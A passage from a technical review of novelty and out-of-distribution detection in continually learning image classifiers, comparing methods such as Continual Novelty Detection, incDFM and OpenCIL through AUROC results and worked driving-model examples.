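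| Shared | SSIL, 50 images per class | 33.0% | 15.0% |

The two settings are not directly comparable, because a network with a shared layer had to choose among all 200 classes instead of 20.

### Four detectors

The detectors were the maximum softmax probability, ODIN, the Mahalanobis score with layer weights, and a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE is a separate network that learns to compress and reconstruct its training data, so it should reconstruct unfamiliar inputs badly. It also has to train on every new task, so it can forget earlier tasks just as the classifier does. Aljundi and colleagues excluded detectors that need all the training data at once. They did not test the energy score, and ViM did not exist yet.

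They tuned each detector with CIFAR-10 as OOD data. For the Mahalanobis score, they added new classes without recomputing the old means.

### Recent, previous and combined AUROC

Aljundi and colleagues report three AUROCs after each stage, each comparing a different set of In images with the same Out images. The recent AUROC uses In images from the latest stage, the previous AUROC uses those from all earlier stages, and the combined AUROC uses all of them.

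A pooled AUROC reported alone can hide a large gap between tasks. Suppose a network with a shared output layer has learned nine tasks with equal numbers of test images. Against the same novel images, its detector reaches an AUROC of 80% on the newest task and 64% on each of the other eight. Each task supplies a ninth of the ID–OOD pairs, so the pooled AUROC is (80 + 8 × 64)/9 ≈ 66%, the same as for a detector that reaches about 66% on every task.

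The gap is even harder to see when the test drops misclassified images. If the network still classifies 80 images of the newest task correctly but only 30 of each older task, the newest task supplies 80 of the 320 remaining images. The pooled AUROC rises to (80 × 80 + 240 × 64)/320 = 68% because forgetting has removed some of the harder comparisons, although the detector is no better on any task.

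With separate output layers, the combined AUROC also depends on whether scores from different layers are comparable. Suppose one layer gives an ID image a score of 0.99 and a novel image 0.9, while another gives an ID image 0.8 and a novel image 0.5. Each layer ranks its own pair correctly, for an AUROC of 100%. When the four images are pooled, the ID image at 0.8 ranks below the novel image at 0.9, and the AUROC drops to 75%. ODIN had this kind of problem on the eight datasets, where it did best on the recent and previous AUROC but fell behind softmax and Mahalanobis on the combined one.

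### Detection for new and old classes

After nine of the ten Tiny ImageNet stages, the maximum softmax probability reached the following AUROCs with separate output layers.

| Learner | Latest stage | Earlier stages |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 80% | 64% |
| MAS | 74% | 75% |
| LwF | 77% | 77% |

Fine-tuning left a gap of 16 points between new and old classes. The 64% covers only old images that the network still classified correctly, so detection got worse even where classification did not fail. MAS and LwF raised the AUROC for earlier stages by 11 and 13 points but lowered it for the latest stage by 6 and 3 points. Aljundi and colleagues see this as an example of the stability–plasticity dilemma, in which constraints that protect old knowledge also make it harder to learn something new. MAS restricts the weights directly, while LwF restricts only the network's outputs, which may be why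 LwF lost less on the latest stage.

Old classes were not always the harder ones. Aljundi and colleagues later retrained the Tiny ImageNet networks with slightly different output layers and averaged the softmax results over the stages.

| Learner | Latest stage | Earlier stages |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 81.6% | 66.1% |
| MAS | 76.7% | 78.1% |
| LwF | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| ER, 25 images per class | 70.5% | 78.4% |
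| ER, 50 images per class | 69.8% | 80.1% |
| SSIL, 25 images per class | 78.6% | 77.6% |
| SSIL, 50 images per class | 77.6% | 78.1% |

With ER, detection was 8 to 10 points worse for the newest classes than for older ones, and a larger buffer widened the gap. In most of the settings tested, classes from the first stage stayed easier to separate from novel images than those from the second or third. LwF on Tiny ImageNet was the exception. Aljundi and colleagues suggest that the first task has an advantage because the network learns it without having to retain earlier classes, while later classes have to compete with classes the network has already learned well.

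More recent networks can still detect old classes worse than new ones. Udayangani and colleagues tested a model with a frozen pretrained backbone, learned prompts and a new type of classifier head that resists forgetting. The model had learned tasks from ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes. It accepted a considerably larger share of OOD images as ID when the ID data came from an older task. The researchers counted all test images from earlier tasks as ID, including misclassified ones, so forgetting may account for more of their gap than it did in the 2021 test.

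### The simplest detector did best

Across the settings, the maximum softmax probability worked best, especially on the combined AUROC. ODIN was consistently worse on that measure, and the Mahalanobis score and the VAE were considerably worse. This ranking reverses the one in the original Mahalanobis paper. Aljundi and colleagues conclude that a detector needs its own protection against forgetting unless it works directly on the network's outputs, which the continual learning method already protects.

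The outdated class means described in the Mahalanobis section fit this explanation but may not be the whole cause. The Mahalanobis score also came last of the four scores compared on OpenOOD v1.5, where the networks never change. In both tests, it had to detect novel images that resemble the learned classes, without tuning on images from the test's own OOD data.

Detection also depended on the learner. The Mahalanobis score did better with ER than with separate output layers, although it did not use the replay buffer. With SSIL, it performed close to chance. Aljundi and colleagues suspect that SSIL preserves the softmax probabilities but degrades the features, which would hurt only the detectors that use features. They did not test this directly.

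All detectors did better on the eight datasets than on Tiny ImageNet, except that the VAE deteriorated rapidly after the first task. The Mahalanobis score stayed high for the latest task and fluctuated for earlier ones. The order of the datasets also affected the results. House numbers come last and look similar to the letters before them, which made the house numbers harder to detect as novel.

### Forgotten images look novel

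Aljundi and colleagues compared Forg with each of the other sets to find out how the detectors score forgotten images. The table gives the AUROC of the softmax score after nine stages of Tiny ImageNet. The first column of figures is the probability that an In image scores higher than a forgotten one, and the second is the probability that a forgotten image scores higher than a novel one. Ideally, both would be near 100%.

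| Learner | In above forgotten | Forgotten above novel |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 68.5% | 45.3% |
| MAS | 86.1% | 37.7% |
| LwF | 87.1% | 38.4% |
| ER, 25 or 50 images per class | 74–78% | 50–51% |
| SSIL, 25 or 50 images per class | 68–70% | 57–58% |

The softmax score separated forgotten images from In fairly well with MAS and LwF, but barely separated them from novel images with any learner. With MAS and LwF, forgotten images tended to score even lower than novel ones, the opposite of the order Aljundi and colleagues had hoped for. A driving model with such a detector would flag a pedestrian it had forgotten how to classify about as readily as an e-scooter rider, a class it had never learned.

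Forgotten images also became harder to separate from In images as the sequence went on. With ER and 25 stored images per class, the AUROC fell from 84.3% after the second stage to 73.5% after the tenth.

On the eight datasets, the detectors could usually distinguish forgotten images from novel ones. After the seventh stage, ODIN ranked forgotten images above novel ones in 95% to 99% of pairs, depending on the learner. But the novel images at that stage were house numbers, while the forgotten ones showed flowers, birds, cars and other subjects, so ODIN could have separated them by the kind of picture.

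Two-dimensional maps of the features suggest why Tiny ImageNet was harder. There, novel images lay between the clusters of learned classes, and forgotten images had moved to the edges of other clusters. Images in either position get uncertain softmax probabilities. On the eight datasets, novel images lay apart from the learned classes.

### Feature length and two new baselines

Aljundi and colleagues also measured the length of the feature vectors. If the last layer has no bias terms, the logit of a class is

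logit = (length of the features) × (length of the class weights) × cos α

where α is the angle between the features and the class weights. Long feature vectors therefore spread the logits apart and raise the top probability. With class weights of length 1 and cosines of 0.9 and 0.3, features of length 10 give logits of 9 and 3 and a top probability of 0.998. Features of length 3 give logits of 2.7 and 0.9 and a top probability of 0.86.

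After the first stage, In images had much longer feature vectors than Out images. In later stages, this difference disappeared for the older classes in networks with separate output layers. Aljundi and colleagues suggest this may have caused the decline in the softmax score, but they observed only a correlation and did not test whether changing the lengths would restore detection.

They then proposed two scores that rely more on angles. Both use the weights of the last layer as a summary of each class, which needs no old images because the weights change along with the network. The first baseline, B1, is the average cosine between an input's features and the class weights, weighted by the softmax probabilities p_c:

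B1(x) = p₁ cos α₁ + … + p_C cos α_C

Suppose the driving model gives a car picture and a novel picture the same probabilities, 0.95 for "car" and 0.05 for "pedestrian". The car's features have cosines of 0.9 and −0.2 with the two class weights, and a length of 2.7. The novel picture's features fit neither class well, with cosines of 0.4 and 0.1, but their length of 9.9 produces the same probabilities. The softmax score is therefore 0.95 for both pictures, while B1 is about 0.85 for the car and 0.39 for the novel picture.

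The second baseline, B2, also measures how firmly an input belongs to its predicted class. It shifts the features one step to make another nearby class more likely, by subtracting the gradient of the classification loss for that class. It then subtracts the cosine for the other class from the cosine for the predicted class and adds the difference to B1. An input that remains much closer to its predicted class after this shift gets a higher score.

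The table gives average AUROC on the retrained Tiny ImageNet networks.

| Learner | Softmax | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 71.0% | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| MAS | 78.2% | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| LwF | 80.3% | 81.1% | 81.6% |
| ER, 25 images per class | 76.6% | 76.4% | 77.7% |
| ER, 50 images per class | 77.8% | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| SSIL, 25 images per class | 77.9% | 75.8% | 76.5% |
| SSIL, 50 images per class | 78.0% | 76.4% | 76.7% |

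Aljundi and colleagues say that their baselines beat softmax in the different settings, but this is fully true only with separate output layers. With a shared output layer, B1 always did worse than softmax, while B2 did better with ER and worse with SSIL. The largest gain was 1.8 points. Replacing fine-tuning with LwF improved the softmax score by 9.3 points, so the choice of learner mattered more than the choice between these three scores.

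### Counting only correctly classified images

The In set leaves out every misclassified image of a learned class. Hendrycks and Gimpel described their ID set the same way in 2016, but used all test images in their vision experiments.

This makes little difference when a network is 95% accurate. But the networks with a shared output layer ended the sequence with an average accuracy between 26% and 33%, so In covered at most about a third of the test images from learned classes. A detector in use would have to score the rest as well.

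Including the forgotten images would have lowered the results for old classes considerably. With fine-tuning on Tiny ImageNet, softmax ranked old images that the network still classified correctly above novel ones in 64% of pairs, and forgotten images above novel ones in 45%. Judging by the accuracy and forgetting figures, the network appears to have forgotten roughly half of the old images it once classified correctly. Including both groups therefore gives an AUROC of about (64 + 45)/2 ≈ 55%, close to chance.

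Dropping misclassified images also makes learners harder to compare, because each is tested on a different In set. A learner that forgets a lot keeps only the old images that were easiest to remember, which probably inflates its AUROC.

Counting only correctly classified images as ID can reverse the ranking of detectors. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared the maximum softmax probability with GradNorm, a score computed from the network's gradients, on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. When all validation images counted as ID, the FPR95 of softmax was 27.5% worse than GradNorm's. When only correctly classified images counted, it was 16.6% better. Softmax tends to give misclassified images low scores, so removing them improves its results. This may partly explain why it won the 2021 experiment.

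Zhu and colleagues argue that a detector should reject any input the model misclassifies, whether its class is known or new, because a wrong label is dangerous in both cases. *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) likewise defines the task by what the deployed model can classify correctly, and *The Devil is in the Wrongly-classified Samples* (Cen, 2023) studies detectors that reject misclassified known inputs along with unknown ones. On this view, a detector is right to give a low score to an image of a pedestrian if the model has forgotten how to classify it.

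Whether that is right depends on what happens to a flagged image. If the car slows down, flagging a pedestrian that the model no longer recognises is the safe choice. If people collect flagged images to teach the model a new class, the pedestrian is a false alarm, and enough such images could far outnumber the novel ones.

### What the design changes and what it keeps

This experiment changes five of the six things that a fixed split keeps constant. The set of learned classes grows, the network changes, and most or all of the old training images are no longer available. Classes move from Out to In when the network learns them, and the detectors run after every stage instead of once.

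Aljundi and colleagues report detection error alongside AUROC, but they compute it with the best possible threshold for each comparison. The experiment therefore cannot show how many cars a driving model would suddenly flag as novel after an update if its threshold stayed the same.

Some of the changes over time may come from the test rather than the networks. The Out set shrinks from nine groups of 20 Tiny ImageNet classes after the first stage to a single group after the ninth, so later results depend on which classes come last. ElAraby and colleagues avoid this by tracking a constant set of OOD images through the whole sequence. Continual Novelty Detection also lacks a jointly trained network for comparison, so with a shared output layer it is unclear how much of the decline comes from learning in sequence and how much from having more classes to tell apart.

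The detectors also have no influence on what the network learns. Each stage brings a complete set of labelled images, whether or not a detector flagged those classes as novel. In open-world recognition, a related field, experts label the inputs the system flags, and the system trains on them. Aljundi and colleagues deliberately separated detection from learning because labels for flagged images are often unavailable and because they considered the full problem too complicated as a starting point. A detector that missed every e-scooter rider would therefore get a poor AUROC, but the driving model would still receive the labelled e-scooter images.

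## incDFM: finding new classes in unlabelled data and then learning them

The 2021 experiment supplied labelled images at every stage. Without them, a system learns a new class only if its detector picks out images of that class, and the detector's mistakes end up in the training set.

### Detect, label, learn

Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, gave this loop a formal definition with three parts:

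- A recognition function assigns each input to a known class or to class 0, a temporary label for unknown inputs.
- A labelling process sorts the unknown inputs into new classes. Ideally a machine would do this, but Bendale and Boult assume that people do.
- An incremental learning function adds a recogniser for each new class without retraining the whole system.

The loop then starts again with more known classes.

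Their algorithm, Nearest Non-Outlier, stores the mean μ_i of each class and a learned matrix W that transforms the features. An input's score for class i is proportional to

1 − ‖Wᵀx − Wᵀμ_i‖ / τ

The score is positive only within a distance τ of the class mean, and the system labels an input unknown if it is farther than τ from every mean. To learn a new class, the system computes one more mean. Softmax probabilities can be overconfident far from the data, and Bendale and Boult also avoid them because adding a class changes the sum that normalises them.

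They learned W on 50 or 200 ImageNet classes, added more classes in steps, and tested the system on known and unknown classes together. With 500 known and 500 unknown classes, Nearest Non-Outlier did almost 74% better than a nearest-mean classifier that could not reject anything. The experiments tested both rejection and learning, but the system did not learn new classes from the inputs it rejected, because those classes came with labels and on a fixed schedule.

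Human labelling corrects a detector's errors only when it flags a known class as novel. If the driving model flags a pedestrian as novel, the labeller writes "pedestrian", which takes a few seconds. But if the model accepts an e-scooter rider as a pedestrian, the labeller never sees the picture and can't correct the mistake.

### Unlabelled batches of old and new images

*incDFM* (Rios, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) learns new classes without a labeller. The system starts with two known classes. At each later task it receives a batch of unlabelled images, half from one new class and half from classes it has already learned. The images from learned classes are also ones it has not seen before, because the batch that introduces a class draws on only 80% of that class's training images and the rest are saved for later batches. The detector selects the images it classifies as new, and the system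 gives all of them the next free class number.

The features come from a ResNet-50 that learned from ImageNet without labels and then stays frozen. For each class, incDFM runs a principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the features of that class vary most. It then measures how much of an input's feature vector those directions fail to reproduce. If T projects a feature vector u onto the directions and T† maps it back, the reconstruction error is

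E(x) = ‖u − T†Tu‖

ViM's residual is similar but uses one subspace for all classes, whereas incDFM uses one per class. Suppose car features vary only along the first direction and pedestrian features only along the second. An image with features (4, 0.5) has an error of 0.5 for cars and 4 for pedestrians, so it is probably a car. An image with features (3, 3) has an error of 3 for both and may be new. E_old is the smallest error over all known classes.

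### Picking the most certain images first

A single threshold on E_old creates a dilemma. A low threshold lets many old images into the new class, and a high one leaves too few new images to describe it. incDFM therefore selects in rounds:

1. Compute E_old for every image in the batch.
2. Take the R per cent of images with the highest E_old and fit a provisional subspace to them.
3. Compute E_new, each image's error under the provisional subspace, and the ratio E_old / (λ · E_new), where λ is a constant weight.
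4. Add the R per cent of remaining images with the highest ratio, refit the subspace to everything selected so far, and return to step 3.
5. Stop after a maximum number of rounds, or when no likely new images remain.

A higher ratio means a sample is more likely to be novel, unlike the scores in earlier sections. Suppose a pedestrian in an odd pose has an E_old of 3, and an e-scooter rider who resembles a pedestrian has an E_old of 2.5. Ranking by E_old alone would put the pedestrian first. After the first round, the provisional subspace describes obvious riders, and E_new is now 0.5 for this rider and 2 for the pedestrian. With λ = 1, the ratios are 5 for the rider and 1.5 for the pedestrian, so the rider comes first.

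To decide when to stop, Rios and colleagues set aside a few images from earlier selections as examples of old classes. According to their *Supplementary Materials*, selection continues as long as some images in the batch have a ratio above a high percentile, such as the 95th, of these examples' ratios. By definition, about 5% of old images lie above the 95th percentile, so the method would find a new class made of old images even in a batch that contained no new class. The experiments include no such batch.

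### What the system keeps

After the last round, incDFM stores the final subspace and never changes it. The stored subspaces cannot go out of date because the network is frozen, but any errors caused by old-class images mistakenly selected as new are also permanent.

A separate classifier with one hidden layer learns the classes from the selected images and the labels the system assigned to them. Its replay buffer stores the features and assigned labels of 5% to 10% of the dataset, so a wrong label can be reused in training at every later task.

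### Fixed-split detectors on the same batches

Rios and colleagues compared incDFM with the Mahalanobis score, the maximum softmax probability and Generalized ODIN, a later variant of ODIN. They also included DFM, which uses the same subspaces as incDFM but selects once, with a single threshold. All methods used the same frozen network.

The table gives AUROC. The first column is for a fixed split, CIFAR-10 against house numbers. In the other columns, classes arrived one at a time, and each method updated itself with the images it had selected. CIFAR-100 is divided into its 20 broad classes and iNaturalist into nine broad groups of species. EMNIST contains handwritten letters.

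| Method | Fixed split | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | iNaturalist | EMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| incDFM | 99.9% | 98.2% | 95.4% | 91.5% | 98.7% |
| DFM | 93.4% | 74.0% | 63.8% | 61.3% | 75.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 93.1% | 75.2% | 58.7% | 60.9% | 67.7% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.2% | 66.6% | 56.4% | 70.3% | 61.1% |
| Generalized ODIN | 95.8% | 81.6% | 53.7% | 75.3% | 63.3% |

The methods designed for fixed splits lost between 14 and 42 points. incDFM lost at most 8.4, and its AUROC hardly declined from task to task. The fixed split is also easier because its novel images come from another dataset. When Rios and colleagues made each task a whole new dataset, using the same eight datasets as Aljundi and colleagues, DFM and the Mahalanobis score both reached about 95%. The softmax score reached 99.9% when it was given the task each image came from, and 69.4% when it was not.

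The comparison favours incDFM in one respect. Rios and colleagues computed its AUROC on separate test images, but only after it had finished selecting images from the batch and already had a subspace for the new class. The Mahalanobis and softmax scores are based only on the old classes. incDFM identifies which images in a collected batch are new. A car that encounters its first e-scooter has a harder task, because it must judge a single image without a batch.

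The single-threshold methods were also very sensitive to the threshold. The supplement reports F1, which combines precision and recall. With the threshold at the 95th percentile of old images, F1 on CIFAR-10 was 40.5% for DFM and 23.1% for the softmax score. In a batch that is half new, this means DFM found roughly a quarter of the new images and the softmax score about one in seven. Much looser thresholds raised F1 to 84.5% for DFM and 70.1% for the softmax score. incDFM's F1 stayed between 93.4% and 94.6% across the settings tested.

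### How errors compound

Suppose the driving model receives three batches, each with 100 images of a new class and 100 of old classes. The counts below are invented, based on the assumption that detection gets ten points worse on both new and old classes with each batch.

| Task | New class | New images found | New images missed | Old images taken for new | Wrong images in the new class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
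| 1 | E-scooter riders | 80 | 20 | 10 | 11% |
| 2 | Cyclists | 70 | 30 | 20 | 22% |
| 3 | Motorcyclists | 60 | 40 | 30 | 33% |

The 20 missed riders probably looked most like pedestrians, so the model learns only from the obvious riders. In the second batch, a less obvious rider may fit neither "pedestrian" nor "e-scooter rider" well and end up among the cyclists. The ten cars and pedestrians in the rider class stretch its subspace, so some cyclists now fit it well enough that the model mistakes them for an old class.

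Over the three tasks, the model misses 90 of 300 new images and mislabels 60 old ones as new. If detection had stayed as accurate as it was in the first task, the model would have missed 60 and mislabelled 30. The detector selects 90 images in each task, so an engineer who monitored only that number would not notice the decline.

In this test, a class that the detector misses entirely cannot count as new later, because its held-back images appear in later batches as "old", although the model never learned them.

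Rios and colleagues measured the effect by updating each method with the images it had selected and, separately, with the truly new ones. The table shows the AUROC on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Updated with truly new images | Updated with its own selection |
|---|---|---|
| incDFM | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| DFM | 83.0% | 74.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 75.8% | 75.2% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 73.8% | 66.6% |
| Generalized ODIN | 87.3% | 81.6% |

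Error propagation lowered DFM by nine points and the softmax score by seven. On CIFAR-100, the softmax score fell from 67.2% to 45.7%, which is below chance. The Mahalanobis score barely changed but was poor with or without error propagation, so propagation explains only part of the gap between a fixed split and a sequence of new classes.

The errors also lowered the classifier's accuracy. At the end of the CIFAR-10 sequence, accuracy was 94.0% when the classifier trained on the truly new images with correct labels, 92.0% with incDFM's selections, 75.2% with DFM's and 59.9% with the softmax score's.

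Training on wrongly labelled images can be worse than leaving them out. In a related experiment, Rios, Ndiour and colleagues (2024) used human labels for 1.25% of the images in each batch from a set of ImageNet-21K classes. A classifier trained on those images alone averaged 76.1% accuracy. When it also trained on its own confident guesses about the other images, accuracy dropped to 61.7%. Their method, CUAL, chooses its guesses with a ratio like incDFM's, and training on them raised its accuracy from 79.1% to 86.6%.

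### When several classes arrive at once

incDFM can number its new classes without human help only because each batch contains exactly one. Rios, Ndiour and colleagues (2024), in *CONCLAD*, call this assumption unrealistic and say that incDFM therefore does not count as fully unsupervised. With several new classes, incDFM treats them all as one. A single subspace then has to cover unrelated images, and it describes none of them well.

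Rios, Sydir and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Continual Open-World Learning*, tested incDFM on five datasets with three pretrained networks. Most batches contained two to five new classes, and twice as many images of old classes as of new ones. incDFM averaged an AUROC of 71.1% and plain DFM 71.3%, so incDFM's repeated selection no longer helped. Their method, COUQ, groups the selected images with K-means clustering and fits a subspace to each group. It averaged 79.1%, or 84.7% when people labelled 1.25% of the images.

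In incDFM's setting, the only possible error on a new image is mistaking it for an old one. With several new classes, the system can also recognise that an image is new but put it in the wrong group.

### He and Zhu: detection before each unsupervised step

He and Zhu (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection In Unsupervised Continual Learning*, build on a system that learns without human labels by clustering each batch of images and treating the clusters as classes. Such systems assume that every image in a batch belongs to a new class. He and Zhu object that nobody can know this without labels, and propose running a detector before each learning step. In their test, images of all learned classes are ID and images of the next task's classes are OOD. The detector may use only the latest task's training data and a small store of older examples.

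They modified the softmax score in two ways to suit a network trained on tasks in sequence. Recency bias gives new classes larger weights in the last layer, so they divide each logit by the length of that class's weight vector. They then divide the top softmax probability by the entropy of the probabilities within the predicted class's task. This entropy is low when one class clearly dominates. Suppose two images both have a top probability of 0.6, and each task has two classes. If the other class in the same task gets 0.05, the entropy is 0.66 and the score is 0.91. If it gets 0.35, the entropy is 0.97 and the score is 0.62.

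He and Zhu split CIFAR-100 into tasks of 5, 10 or 20 classes and averaged the results over all steps.

| Score | AUROC, 5 classes per task | AUROC, 10 per task | AUROC, 20 per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 67.9% | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Energy | 70.7% | 71.4% | 70.6% |
| ODIN | 72.3% | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| He and Zhu | 75.4% | 73.6% | 72.9% |

Their FPR95 was still 79% to 82%, so a learner using this detector at that threshold would miss about four fifths of the new images.

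In the experiments, the learner does not use the detector's output. The next batch always contains only new classes, with all their training images, which is 2,500 images for a task of five classes and 10,000 for a task of twenty. The novel group is therefore perfectly pure, which is the assumption He and Zhu criticise. They leave mixed batches, and learning from the detector's output, to future work.

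### OpenHAIV: the whole pipeline

Xiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OpenHAIV*, present a software framework in which a detector flags unknown images, K-means clustering divides them into classes, and a continual learning method trains the network on the clustered images. They tested it on OpenEarthSensing, which has 157,674 aerial and satellite images in 189 classes. The network first learned 94 classes with labels and reached an accuracy of 91.3%. It then received one unlabelled batch that mixed images from known classes with images from the other 95.

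The table shows the detectors' results on fixed splits and in the pipeline. The last three columns give the final accuracy over all 189 classes with three learning methods.

| Detector | Fixed-split AUROC, near / far | Accuracy on known images | Accuracy on unknown images | Learning without Forgetting | Elastic weight consolidation | iCaRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.4% / 93.9% | 91.2% | 55.0% | 42.1% | 28.9% | 50.3% |
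| Maximum logit | 88.6% / 96.1% | 90.6% | 63.9% | 44.1% | 29.8% | 51.3% |
| ViM | 90.4% / 98.8% | 93.5% | 60.0% | 43.5% | 31.3% | 33.8% |

ViM had the best AUROC in the fixed split, but with iCaRL it led to the worst final accuracy by more than 16 points. The maximum logit found more unknown images than any other detection method and gave the best result with two of the three learning methods. AUROC does not depend on a single threshold, but the learner receives only the images flagged at one threshold.

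Xiang and colleagues attribute the drop from 91% to old images that were mistaken for new ones. Their table cannot confirm this, because it includes no run in which the learner received correct labels for the second batch. Forgetting, poor clustering and the doubling of the number of classes would also lower accuracy. The experiment has only one update, so it cannot show whether errors build up.

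The mixed batch is more realistic than He and Zhu's pure one, but the arrival of 95 new classes at once, as many as the network had already learned, is less realistic. K-means also needs the number of groups as an input, and in deployment the number of new classes in a batch is unknown.

### How large and how pure a novel group would be

The share of flagged images that are actually new depends heavily on how common new classes are. Suppose a detector flags 63.9% of new images and 9.4% of old ones, as the maximum logit appears to have done in OpenHAIV. If the batch contains equal numbers of both, 87% of the flagged images are new. With ten old images for every new one, the share falls to 40%, so most of the images treated as a new class are old. A street camera would record far more than ten pedestrians for every rider of a newly invented vehicle, so the share would be lower still.

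Rios and colleagues tested incDFM on CIFAR-10 with mixes ranging from equal numbers of old and new images to four old images per new one. Across that range, its AUPR, with new images as the positive class, fell only from 98.2% to 95.0%, while Generalized ODIN's fell from 79.7% to 45.1%. Part of such a drop comes from the changing mix itself, since the AUPR of random guessing also falls, from 50% to 20%.

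Other benchmarks also include plenty of images of the new classes. One CIFAR-100 set-up in *Continual Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) has 400 unlabelled images of each new class and 25 of each known one. In practice, a new class would more likely start with a handful of images among thousands from known classes.

*Incremental Generalized Category Discovery* (Zhao and Mac Aodha, 2023) builds a more natural stream from the dates and locations of iNaturalist photographs. The first stage covers North America and Europe up to 2016, and later stages add other continents. The three later stages contain 972, 3,040 and 4,324 species, mixing new species with some of the old ones. A species can look very different on another continent, whereas incDFM assumes that old classes keep their appearance. Without labels after the first stage, the best method correctly grouped 12.7% to 16.1% of the images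 of new species, compared with 60% to 64% for a network trained with all the labels.

Ambiguous images remain the main obstacle in more recent work. In *Virtual Category-Guided Continual Generalized Category Discovery*, Xiong, Lai and Wang (2026) use temporary "virtual" categories for images that fit neither a known class nor a clear new group, so that the network can learn from these images without relying on a label that may be wrong.

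## OpenCIL and a larger benchmark: detectors combined with continual learners

Aljundi and colleagues tested four detectors on a handful of continual learners, too few to show which detector suits which learner. Two later benchmarks test many combinations under the same conditions. *OpenCIL* (Miao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) combines four class-incremental learners with 15 detectors. The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Pattern Recognition* in March 2026; the figures below are from the preprint. In December 2025, Gupta and colleagues combined 15 learners with 14 detectors.

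Miao and colleagues took their novel images from datasets outside the learning sequence, while Gupta and colleagues used images from classes that the network would learn later.

### The two designs

| | Miao and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learners | 4 | 15 |
| Detectors | 9 post-hoc, 6 that train an extra layer | 14 post-hoc, also combined with 3 training methods |
| ID data | CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K | CIFAR-100 |
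| Number of tasks | 5, 10 or 20 | 5, 10 or 20 |
| OOD data | Six other datasets | Classes of later tasks |
| Replay buffer | 2,000 images, or 20,000 for ImageNet | 2,000 images |
| Joint training for comparison | With four detectors | With all detectors |

Both groups trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 and repeated each experiment three times. Six of the learners matter most for the results:

- iCaRL combines replay with distillation and assigns an input to the class whose average features are nearest. After each task, it recomputes the averages from its stored images.
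- BiC trains a small correction of the logits on stored images that it kept out of the main training.
- WA (weight aligning) rescales the last-layer weights of the new classes so that they are as long, on average, as those of the old classes.
- FOSTER trains an additional feature extractor for each task, then compresses the enlarged network to its original size.
- LwF (Learning without Forgetting) uses distillation without a replay buffer.
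- DynamicER adds a feature extractor for each task and keeps the earlier ones unchanged.

Miao and colleagues tested iCaRL, BiC, WA and FOSTER. Gupta and colleagues tested neither WA nor FOSTER.

Six of the OpenCIL detectors need training, which could make the learner forget more. Miao and colleagues avoid this by freezing the network after each task and training an additional final layer for ten epochs. They use this layer only for detection, and the next task continues from the original final layer. The choice of detector therefore has no effect on classification accuracy.

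### OpenCIL's results

The table gives accuracy and AUROC in per cent, with CIFAR-100 before the slash and ImageNet-1K after it. All figures are averaged over the steps of a ten-task sequence, and AUROC is also averaged over six OOD datasets. NNGuide weights the energy score by an input's similarity to its nearest training images, and NPOS trains the extra layer on artificial outliers. BER is the method Miao and colleagues propose.

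| | iCaRL | BiC | WA | FOSTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 60.1 / 44.4 | 61.7 / 49.6 | 65.9 / 52.2 | 66.0 / 52.3 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 67.8 / 63.8 | 66.7 / 67.5 | 70.5 / 66.0 | 71.7 / 67.6 |
| ODIN | 70.1 / 68.4 | 69.8 / 71.1 | 71.9 / 67.9 | 74.7 / 70.2 |
| Energy | 70.4 / 65.6 | 69.8 / 70.2 | 73.0 / 66.6 | 75.8 / 69.4 |
| ReAct | 68.8 / 55.7 | 70.6 / 66.6 | 74.9 / 63.9 | 76.2 / 65.2 |
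| NNGuide | 72.1 / 66.5 | 68.7 / 70.6 | 75.6 / 68.7 | 75.9 / 67.6 |
| NPOS | 73.2 / 68.1 | 67.0 / 70.4 | 74.3 / 68.0 | 75.9 / 70.3 |
| BER | 74.2 / 68.8 | 71.8 / 71.9 | 76.8 / 69.1 | 76.4 / 70.5 |

No combination of detector and continual learner reached an AUROC of 77%. The lowest FPR95 was 74.6% on CIFAR-100 and 86.8% on ImageNet. A detector that scored at random would have an FPR95 of 95%.

On CIFAR-100, the two most accurate learners, WA and FOSTER, also detected OOD images best. On ImageNet, BiC was less accurate than WA but had a higher average AUROC, 69.4% against 67.0%. Miao and colleagues suggest that all four learners were too inaccurate on ImageNet for the differences to matter. The choice of OOD data may also have contributed, because their ImageNet test includes Species, Textures and ImageNet-O. These datasets contain many images of ImageNet classes, which lower the scores of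 better networks more.

The best detector depended on the learner. ReAct beat the energy score by almost two points with WA on CIFAR-100, but trailed it by ten with iCaRL on ImageNet. ReAct, NNGuide and two other post-hoc detectors use statistics of the training data, and Miao and colleagues computed these statistics from the current task and the replay buffer. By the last step on CIFAR-100, the data from these two sources included 500 images of each of the ten newest classes but only about 22 of each older class. OpenCIL does not include the Mahalanobis score or ViM, which also rely on stored statistics.

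Detectors that train an extra layer had an average AUROC 0.6 to 2.7 points higher than that of post-hoc detectors in seven of the eight combinations of learner and dataset. The exception was WA on CIFAR-100, where their average was 0.6 points lower.

Detection was worse when the learner received the same classes in more, smaller tasks. The next table shows the AUROC averaged over all detectors and the four learners.

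| Number of tasks | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73.2% | 71.1% |
| 10 | 71.8% | 67.8% |
| 20 | 70.9% | 64.4% |

The extra updates seem to cause this decline, since the number of learned classes cannot explain it. With five tasks of 20 CIFAR-100 classes, the network has learned 60 classes on average over the steps. With twenty tasks of five classes, the average is 52.5, which should make detection slightly easier.

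### Two biases

Miao and colleagues looked at the softmax confidence of iCaRL on CIFAR-100 to find out which images caused the errors. They describe two biases, both of which grew with the number of steps:

- The network was less confident on images of old classes than on images of new ones. Some old images scored below OOD images, so a detector would reject them.
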